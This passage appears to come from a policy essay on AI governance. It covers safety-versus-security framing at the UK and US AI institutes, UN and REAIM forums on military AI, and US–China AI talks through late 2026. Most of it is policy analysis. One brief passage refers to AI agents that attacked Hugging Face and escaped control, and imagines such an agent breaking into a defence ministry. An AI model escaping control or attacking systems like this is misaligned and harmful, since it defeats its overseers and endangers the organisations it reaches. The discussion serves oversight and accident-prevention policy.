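Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute worry less about Chinese readers than about how much danger everyone comes to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) discusses risk thresholds, the levels of harm a society will tolerate from a technology. Engineers in older industries work to such thresholds. Aircraft designers, for example, generally have to show that a catastrophic failure is likely less than once in a billion flight hours. Governments have not agreed on similar thresholds for AI.

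Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own judgements. These groups point to an arms race with China and to speculative threats to human existence, which makes delay look more dangerous than a faulty system. They also replace established safety engineering with vaguer methods that are still called "safety". Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". Armed forces then adopt general-purpose models that would not pass the tests they apply to other critical equipment. Because enemies can attack these weak systems, the policy damages the national security it was meant to protect.

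An invented example shows how the threshold could move. Suppose an air-defence system mistakes an airliner for a bomber once in 10,000 cases. Officials who ask what the public would tolerate might demand an error rate of one in a million. If they ask whether the system would leave them better off against a rival that already has one, they might accept it as it is, even though it is no less dangerous to airline passengers.

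The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) applied part of this argument to Britain. It took the UK institute's partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that weaknesses in these models could themselves threaten national security.

The argument is convincing about what can happen when officials judge risk by comparison with a rival, but it is harder to apply to the renaming. The British government said from the outset that its institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions, so the institute had no official threshold to lower. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to talk of existential risk as well as of an arms race, so the old British mandate, with its tests for loss of control, would not have satisfied them either. They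 describe how standards could fall but do not measure how much risk officials accepted before and after the language changed.

### What the security framing won

Supporters of the security framing reply that safety institutes need expertise, money and political protection, and that the framing is a good way to get them. The argument about expertise is the easiest to accept. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers have to know which details are dangerous, and many of the people who know have security clearances and work in government laboratories. But both institutes had begun to draw on such people before their names changed, so it isn't obvious that they needed new names to get access to secrets.

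The argument that Britain adopted the security framing to get money is weak for a similar reason. In 2023, when ministers were still talking about humanity, they said the taskforce from which the institute grew was already "investing more than any other nation". The security framing did not attract that funding, though it may have helped to protect it later.

Political survival is a better argument for the turn to national security, at least for the American institute. The Trump administration disliked much of what it associated with "AI safety", and could have closed the institute if it had wanted to stop testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the conversion as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

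The protection turned out to be limited. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the White House was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with three companies. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order gave important roles to the Treasury and the NSA.

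CAISI's defenders in Congress also appealed to rivalry with China. Responding to the reported halt in a letter to the White House, the Republican senator Ted Budd praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones (Budd, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that CAISI was refusing to publish findings about how Chinese AI manipulates content (Khanna, 2026). The framing had won CAISI supporters in both parties, but it had also made testing a natural job for the security agencies, which have less reason to publish results.

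CAISI published again in July, but its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both covered Chinese models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it. The White House later declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Foreign institutes could therefore read about the weaknesses of Chinese models more easily than about how the US government tests American ones.

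Britain's experience supports the reply much better, because its institute (AISI) still appears interested in accidents. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work. It lists among its current research areas whether AI systems behave as intended, whether people can control systems that don't, and how AI might influence people's views. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how people oversee AI systems today, whether that oversight will hold up as the systems become more capable, and what could weaken it.

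### Effects on cooperation

Cooperation among allies continued after the renaming. Besides the joint test of Kimi K3, AISI announced an agreement with the Australian institute in May 2026 to share research findings, and a joint statement with Germany in June. The international network also continued, and in 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on AI agents, testing for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The published list of nine participants does not include the United States. That may reflect the new administration's dislike of international AI bodies more than the centre's new name.

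In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The members dropped "safety" from the name without replacing it with "security", perhaps because every government could still accept "measurement". NIST uses the new name and has publicised the network's list of good practices for testing, so the United States has not abandoned the network.

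The network had already excluded China before the renaming, when every member still talked about safety, and the inner group at Bletchley Park had done much the same a year earlier. The American mandate may have made it harder for China to join later, because one member now has instructions to assess "adversary" systems and secure its own dominance of standards. This prediction is reasonable but untested, since the network has not publicly offered China a place.

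A more practical sign would be Chinese companies letting the institutes test models before release, as some American companies do. Kimi K3 was already available when the British and American testers published their results, and its hosting arrangements limited them to some of their usual tests.

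## The United Nations and the REAIM summits: separate forums for military AI

The AI safety summits could leave out armed forces partly because governments discuss military AI elsewhere. The United Nations (UN) runs civilian and military talks side by side, and its main civilian bodies may not deal with military uses. Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits on military AI in 2023. Supporters of separate forums expect them to keep military disputes out of civilian talks and to attract people who understand weapons. Critics reply that armed forces increasingly use the same general-purpose models as civilians, so no forum can sensibly discuss only one kind of use.

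### The civilian bodies and their limits

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, passed its first resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States drafted one on safe and trustworthy systems, and China drafted one on helping developing countries build skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote and covered only non-military AI. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly began to consider military AI only in the session that opened later that year. Until then, states had discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN.

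In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two civilian bodies, and its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They publish a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and other organisations together for up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Its subjects include safe and trustworthy systems, human oversight, human rights and open-source models.

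A clause in the preamble limits the work of both bodies to "the non‑military domain". In a United Nations draft from June 2025, the limit applied only to the resolution itself, which might have left the panel's scientists free to decide whether to look at armed forces. By the draft of 17 July, negotiators had extended it to the work of both bodies. The panel can therefore review research on how often a model misreads photographs, but not on what happens when an army uses the same model to look for targets.

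European law has similar gaps. The EU's AI Act exempts exclusively military or national-security systems, partly because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army must still follow the Act when it puts the model on the market, but the Act does not govern how the army uses it. A system built for an army also comes under the Act if somebody later uses it for civilian purposes.

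The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty does not cover national defence, which the organisation's 1949 founding statute also excludes from its work. Governments also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

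### Talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement among 128 states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a group of government experts has led the discussion there of whether autonomous weapons need new rules. Decisions require consensus, so a few determined governments can block them.

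*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), written for a yearbook on armaments and disarmament, reviews the experts' work. Most states were willing to describe these weapons as ones that, once activated, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. But after more than a decade of talks, states had still not agreed on a definition. They disagreed about how to describe the human role, which weapons to include and whether to keep the word "lethal". Russia and Türkiye wanted a definition before they would discuss regulation.

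Parts of this discussion bear on accidents. Most states, with Russia the most notable exception, agreed that humanitarian law already prohibits weapons whose behaviour nobody can reasonably anticipate or control. They disagreed about weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace afterwards. Austria, Mexico and Pakistan, among others, thought the law prohibited these too. The United States objected that this view mistook practices that help a state comply with the law for compliance itself. Large language models raise the same problem, since engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

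António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the convention's members ended a review conference on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate one. They gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law was enough. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but they could not outvote the opponents under the consensus rule.

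The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Even the treaty the Red Cross wants would cover only part of military AI. Software that plans supplies, sorts intelligence or recommends targets to an officer falls outside the usual description of an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides whether to fire.

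### The General Assembly's votes on military AI

The UN General Assembly took up these wider uses in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), a resolution that the Netherlands and South Korea drafted. In it, states affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. According to Palayer and Bruun, Russia complained that the terms were unclear, that the discussion was scattered among too many bodies, and that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states.

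A year later the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a resolution to hold three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* points out that the United States opposed it, despite having voted for the 2024 resolution. The United States' *Explanation of vote* promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegation feared the resolution could lead to centralised control over the technology and over American "warfighters", though it welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. Since the resolution provided only for an exchange of views, the Americans were objecting mainly to where the talks might lead.

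The Assembly approved the talks anyway, and states met in Geneva in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the talks as a new forum on the military uses of AI. Along with the weapons convention and REAIM, this gave states at least three places to discuss the subject, which lends some weight to Russia's complaint about scattered talks.

The table lists the main votes on military AI alongside two on civilian AI. The December 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

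| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | For |
| Civilian panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote | – | – | – |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |
| Civilian AI governance, November 2026 (committee) | 79 | 57 | 47 | Objected |

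China did not vote against any of the military resolutions. It abstained on autonomous weapons but not on military AI in general. China was therefore closer to most of the world on this subject than the United States was in 2025, although its votes are weak evidence of what Chinese forces do.

In the nuclear resolution, states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that contain AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (Harjani and Liu, 2026), the remaining nuclear-armed states either opposed it too or abstained. Yet the American and Chinese presidents had agreed a year earlier that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government may accept a principle in a joint statement with one rival but oppose an Assembly resolution that demands it. The resolution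 also included the goal of eliminating all nuclear weapons, which gave nuclear-armed states another reason not to support it.

### REAIM from The Hague to A Coruña

The Dutch organisers planned REAIM so that it would not compete with the weapons talks. In a call for proposals, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) left autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora" and offered a broader discussion of military AI. It invited companies, universities and campaign groups as well as governments.

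About 2,000 people attended the REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) reports that 57 states represented there, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, agreed on a Call to Action. The United States and China had therefore both endorsed a text on military AI nine months before they signed the Bletchley Declaration.

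The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) was cautious. Its endorsers asked for research, training, national strategies and an exchange of lessons about reducing risk. They accepted that adopting AI too slowly might leave a country at "a military disadvantage", and that adopting it before enough testing might cause "inadvertent harm". Governments that might have to choose between speed and safety were therefore describing much the same choice that teams face in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

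The next summit took place in Seoul in September 2024. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 states that endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, and Palayer and Bruun later counted 63. The United States endorsed it. China, India and Israel took part in the summit but did not endorse the text. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

The Blueprint from REAIM (2024) describes the risks in more detail: design flaws, biased data, malicious use, and the possibility that AI could cause miscalculation or escalation in a conflict. It calls for safeguards against malfunctions, testing, and confidence-building measures. It also singles out systems that support decisions in combat, which the weapons talks largely leave out. According to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*, South Korean officials said that much of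 the document overlapped with existing principles, including American ones.

One addition concerned human control of actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. China accepted a similar principle with the United States two months after refusing the Blueprint, so this passage probably wasn't the reason for its refusal. China may have objected to other parts of the Blueprint, or to joining a group made up mostly of US partners.

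The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew 85 countries. Only 35 endorsed its text on the day, and neither the United States nor China did (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters). More joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 countries, including Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which is at war.

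The text, called Pathways to Action, deals with accidents more fully than the earlier ones. In it, the endorsers of REAIM (2026) recognised loss of control and unexpected "emergent behaviours" as risks. They asked armed forces to do the following, among other things:

- test each system for a defined use, and certify it where appropriate
- train the people who will operate it before they use it in earnest
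- keep records and have a way to report incidents and learn from them
- consider arrangements for communicating with other states in a crisis

They also wanted researchers who test AI to prepare for rapid advances, possibly including artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China | Accident topics in the text |
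|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Harm from premature adoption |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 to 63 | Yes | No | Design flaws, malfunctions, human control of nuclear use |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35, later 45 | No | No | Loss of control, emergent behaviour, incident reporting |

Waldersee's article says China did not endorse the 2023 text either, but GCSP's account from the time and Harjani and Liu's account both include China among the endorsers.

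Support fell as the texts became more specific, and there is some evidence that the two are connected. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to hold themselves back compared with their adversaries. He argued that because Russia and China are moving fast, the Netherlands and its partners must urgently develop military AI and work on using it responsibly.

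Other causes were unrelated to the wording. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Harjani and Liu mention the fear in early 2026 that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as a delay that had slowed the summits' momentum. The American refusal is also hard to explain by the choice of venue. REAIM is separate from the UN, and the United States had welcomed engagement outside the UN when explaining its vote there a few months earlier.

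The endorsers also went backwards on nuclear weapons by leaving the Seoul passage on them out of the A Coruña text. An expert commission set up by REAIM had proposed a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. Harjani and Liu found none of these proposals in the text. They thought nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, and that governments in general are wary of paying for new bodies.

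### The American declaration

At the summit in The Hague, the United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement of ten principles. Few countries endorsed it at first. Palayer and Bruun explain that some saw its reference to AI in nuclear command as legitimising nuclear weapons, so the United States dropped the reference and issued a revised version in November 2023. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

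The nuclear passage lost support from countries that reject nuclear weapons. The later UN resolution looked forward to eliminating those weapons, and countries that have them did not vote for it. Satisfying both groups is hard in a large forum, even when no country openly favors letting a machine start a nuclear war.

The declaration's endorsers met in Washington in March 2024 and formed three working groups. One deals with assurance, meaning evidence that a system will work as intended. Its members discuss strict guidelines for defined uses, thorough testing, safeguards against errors and ways for a human to override the system. The second covers training and clear documentation for military personnel, and the third covers legal reviews and supervision by senior officials.

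Preventing military accidents requires this kind of detail, and the groups were set up to exchange it. But Palayer and Bruun describe the declaration as a way to align "like-minded states". Allies can learn from one another about faulty software, but they can't agree with China on how each side should respond if a faulty drone crosses a border.

### Whether separation protects the civilian talks

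The best evidence for separate forums is how differently the UN General Assembly received two proposals in 2025. In August it created the civilian panel and Dialogue without a vote. In December the United States and Russia opposed a proposal for three days of informal talks on military AI. If negotiators had combined the two subjects in one resolution, the panel would probably have met some of the same resistance.

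But excluding military AI did not keep the UN's discussions of civilian AI free of conflict for long. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions and objections from both the United States and the EU. Russia had written the draft with co-sponsors that included Belarus and North Korea, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), which gives 42 abstentions. A Russian diplomat, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory for countries that wanted a digital future not dictated by certain states and corporations. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

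On these figures, the Assembly was far more divided over a civilian text than over a military one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many governments that opposed Russia's draft might have accepted similar words from another sponsor, and the Dutch and South Korean resolutions asked for very little. But the sponsor and the question of who would gain authority over AI still seem to have mattered more than whether the subject was military, and a clause that excludes weapons can't remove disputes over either.

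The claim about expertise is more convincing. In A Coruña, governments discussed operator fatigue, chains of command, rules of engagement and investigations after an operation. A summit organised by science ministries would probably not have reached these subjects. Military personnel also know from experience how equipment fails when the crew is tired and the enemy is trying to deceive it, which laboratory tests may not show.

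A forum with the right experts can still lack the right working methods. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement, American and Soviet naval officers met privately every year to discuss specific complaints. REAIM has been a series of large public meetings that end in a declaration, and Harjani and Liu found no sign at the end of the third that there would be a fourth. In Seoul, according to South Korea's foreign ministry, Korean companies also promoted their products to foreign visitors. People who sell military AI know a great deal about its faults, but they have little reason to discuss them candidly at a sales event.

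REAIM also lacks full participation from the most important rivals. Russia was absent from Seoul, and China and the United States have each declined to endorse at least one text. The separate forum has therefore brought some military expertise to middle-sized powers without connecting the countries whose forces are most likely to confront each other in a crisis.

### One model with two uses

REAIM's participants acknowledged the difficulty with a strict division at the outset, observing in their 2023 Call to Action that AI development takes place "primarily in the civil domain". By 2026 they were urging states, companies and universities to support research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and robustness (a model's ability to keep working under unusual or hostile conditions). Civilian safety researchers study the same subjects, often using the same models.

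Critics of separation have a clear example in the 2026 war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal and other American news organisations reported that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had used Anthropic's Claude during the strikes that began on 28 February. Staff reportedly used it to assess intelligence, identify possible targets and simulate battles. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company's dispute with the Department of Defense.

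The reports relied heavily on unnamed sources, and they do not show that Claude chose a target by itself or how often its suggestions were wrong. The general claim is still credible, because Anthropic and the department would have had little reason to argue publicly about limits on military use if the armed forces had no serious plans for the model.

Claude is also a product that people use to write software and summarise documents. A model that tends to state invented facts with confidence may do so for a student or for an intelligence analyst, but different bodies would deal with the two cases. The UN's civilian panel may not examine the analyst's case. The weapons talks would probably not cover it either, because an officer still decides whether to fire. REAIM does cover it. In A Coruña, governments agreed that such systems should support human judgement and not replace it. The United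 States did not endorse that text, though the Biden administration had endorsed the less specific Blueprint in 2024.

Critics are therefore right that the technology can't be cleanly divided into civilian and military, but that doesn't mean governments must discuss every use in the same forum. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation applies to civil aircraft and excludes military ones. Governments have kept civil aviation rules separate for eighty years, even though companies build aircraft for both markets. The US Navy, for example, flies a patrol aircraft based on the Boeing 737 airliner.

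The Chicago convention requires governments to consider the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their military ones. The UN's AI resolutions contain no comparable duty, and the clause on the panel and Dialogue makes exchange between the forums harder. The navy can also learn a good deal from tests of the civilian version of an airframe, because an airframe has a limited range of uses. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, however, and the AI Now Institute argued that good results on some of them are weak evidence about the rest. Separate forums could work for AI, but they would need a regular way to pass on what each learns about shared models.

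### Accidents that fall between the two tracks

The simplest example is a fault that first appears in military use. Suppose an intelligence unit discovers that a commercial model misreads dates in translated documents, so that old reports about a building look new. Hospitals and courts that use the model would benefit from knowing this. Under the A Coruña text, the unit's government should have a way to report such an incident, but the text does not specify who should receive the report. Governments also share information only where this is "consistent with national security". Participants in the Global Dialogue may exchange "lessons learned", but only about non-military AI. If the unit tells the company, the company might correct the fault for everyone.

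Accidents involving civilian AI systems can also affect armed forces and provoke a military response. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a defence ministry, the civilian Dialogue could discuss why they had escaped control, but not how the ministry should avoid mistaking the break-in for a foreign attack. REAIM's proposals for crisis communication are meant for situations "where AI is applied in the military domain", which doesn't describe a stray commercial agent.

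Advanced systems that governments build for themselves are a more serious omission. A defence ministry could train a very capable model exclusively for military use, perhaps in secret. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty would not apply to it, and the UN panel could not assess it. The weapons talks would cover it only if it became part of a weapon that selected its own targets. In A Coruña, governments mentioned artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but only as advances that might outpace testing methods. The United States and China, the countries most likely to attempt such a project, have not accepted that statement.

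Separate rules might also encourage a government to move risky work into its defence ministry. If civilian projects face inspection and military ones do not, officials who want to avoid delay have a reason to label their projects as military. There is no public evidence that a government has done so for this purpose. But Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying oversight of civilian AI would create the same incentive, and stricter enforcement would strengthen it.

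AI in nuclear command has the opposite problem, because several bodies have discussed it but none has secured the agreement of the countries with nuclear weapons. The weapons convention covers only conventional arms. The United States removed the nuclear reference from its declaration, and the latest REAIM text no longer includes one. The General Assembly still addresses the subject, but no country with nuclear weapons voted in favor, so the only commitments left are those that a few nuclear powers have made themselves.

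Governments can reconsider part of this arrangement in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when they may decide whether to continue the panel's and Dialogue's terms of reference. They could keep the Dialogue civilian and still let the panel's scientists review published research on military accidents. The scientists could do that without access to classified tests or permission to recommend limits on weapons. But governments would have to reopen the clause they widened in 2025, and the United States has since become more hostile to any UN role in AI.

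## Official talks between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China are the rivals most likely to face each other in a crisis involving advanced AI, and neither has endorsed the latest REAIM text. They have talked directly about AI under Presidents Biden and Trump, but the talks have been brief and have produced only a few sentences of agreement, some of them about military AI.

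### Two refusals by the Chinese military

The Pentagon made the earliest American requests for talks. Gregory Allen worked on AI policy there before he joined the think tank CSIS. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* (2022), he wrote that the Pentagon had twice asked for talks on the risks of military AI, and that the Chinese military had refused both times.

In a 2021 position paper on regulating military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China's diplomats publicly warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation, weaken trust between states and escalate conflicts. Another part of the Chinese state, however, would not discuss the danger with the Americans. The Chinese armed forces take their orders from the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, so the foreign ministry can't send officers to a meeting that the commission doesn't want.

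Allen's account comes from the American side, and we can only guess at the Chinese military's reasons. It may think it is behind and not want to show by how much. It may also suspect that the United States wants to collect intelligence, as Pakistani officers did when the Americans offered to help guard Pakistan's warheads. The refusals are some of the clearest evidence for keeping military topics out of AI safety forums, because the Pentagon asked to discuss military AI and got no meeting.

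### Geneva, May 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks and safety of AI in general. They did not promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons or the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that they were about to do so.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator, but it did not list its defence ministry among the participants.

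The two governments issued no joint statement. The Americans described the discussion as candid and constructive, and said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The talks did not resume while Biden was president.

Later commentators blamed the talks' problems on a mismatch between technical experts and foreign-policy officials. The two public accounts suggest that export controls also did considerable damage to the talks. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips largely because it feared the Chinese military would use them, but China saw the restrictions as an attack on its economy. Disputes over chips could therefore take up much of a forum's time even if it excluded weapons from its agenda.

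### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi had more success on a much smaller subject. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary that Lonergan quotes. They also agreed that military AI called for prudence and responsibility. China's official summary contained the same points, so neither government could later deny having accepted them.

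The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems used to inform the person making it. Two months earlier, in the REAIM Blueprint from Seoul, governments had called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, but China had not endorsed the Blueprint.

The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose an AI system combines radar and satellite data and wrongly warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president, with no time to check, orders a launch. A human has made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires, but the system's error has caused the war.

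Neither government explained what counts as human control or offered a way to check it. The promise also required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine make the decision. But a state that fears an attack could kill its leaders has a reason to automate retaliation, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose. If an official proposes such a system, colleagues can cite the public promise against it.

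### From Beijing to the White House, 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Chinese officials were less specific. According to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said in July that China was willing to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, but did not say what the consensus was.

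Preparations became public in early September. According to a summary on the Chinese-language site Chinesepress, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to discuss AI safety risks mid-month, with Bessent leading for the United States. It would be their first formal meeting devoted to AI in Trump's second term. When a journalist asked for confirmation, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

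Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices on 20 September. The Americans proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks had left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. The following day, Phoenix Television, a Hong Kong broadcaster, quoted Bessent as saying that both sides had already agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

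Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Late the next evening, the White House published a list of results, summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The dialogue would next meet by November. The countries had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

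China described a looser understanding. In the readout of the White House meeting from Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together to prevent its misuse. He wanted humans to keep control of the technology. He also said each country should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other, which was probably a complaint about export controls. Xinhua did not mention an incident channel or a new name for AI.

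Journalists then asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the name. A spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The White House had announced an agreement, but the spokesperson politely acknowledged only an American preference. Although the name is a small matter, this difference is a reason to look for Chinese confirmation of the larger claims.

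| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision | The same |
| Name for AI, September 2026 | Both agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | New dialogue, to meet next by November | The two sides can continue their dialogue |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Not in the readout |
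| Military decisions, November 2026 | Humans must be involved, according to Bessent | Not in the readout, which asks for human control of AI in general |

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement about military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

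China's readout does not confirm this. According to Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely, guard against risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He did not mention armed forces, weapons or military decisions in this passage. The report said that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", and it did not mention military use there either. It uses the ordinary Chinese word for AI in Xi's remarks and the American term only in Trump's.

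Bessent's account may be accurate despite this silence. Leaders discuss more than their governments publish, and Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons two years earlier. Someone who thinks that AI must always remain under human control would presumably think so about air strikes too. But China has not publicly made the commitment that Bessent described. So far he is the only official to have reported the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, whereas both governments published the Lima sentence.

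Bessent's descriptions of the agreement in a CNBC interview also don't quite match. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

If the agreement covers every military decision, it would forbid weapons that both countries may consider essential. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor may be too slow. If the agreement covers only the launch of a major operation, it allows the gun, but also almost everything else that AI might do after a commander gives the first order. An army could let software choose thousands of targets once a general had approved the campaign.

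Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four short points. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI. The declaration would have been a suitable place for the American and Chinese leaders to put a rule about humans and military AI in writing, though they would have needed Russia's consent.

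### Whether the November exchange took place

The White House had promised another exchange on AI by November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible department but did not name it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

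In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. A week later the exchange was still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

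It is unclear whether a separate session of the dialogue took place. The two presidents talked about AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there too. But Xinhua's report of the leaders' meeting does not describe such a session, and Bessent presented the result as an agreement between the presidents.

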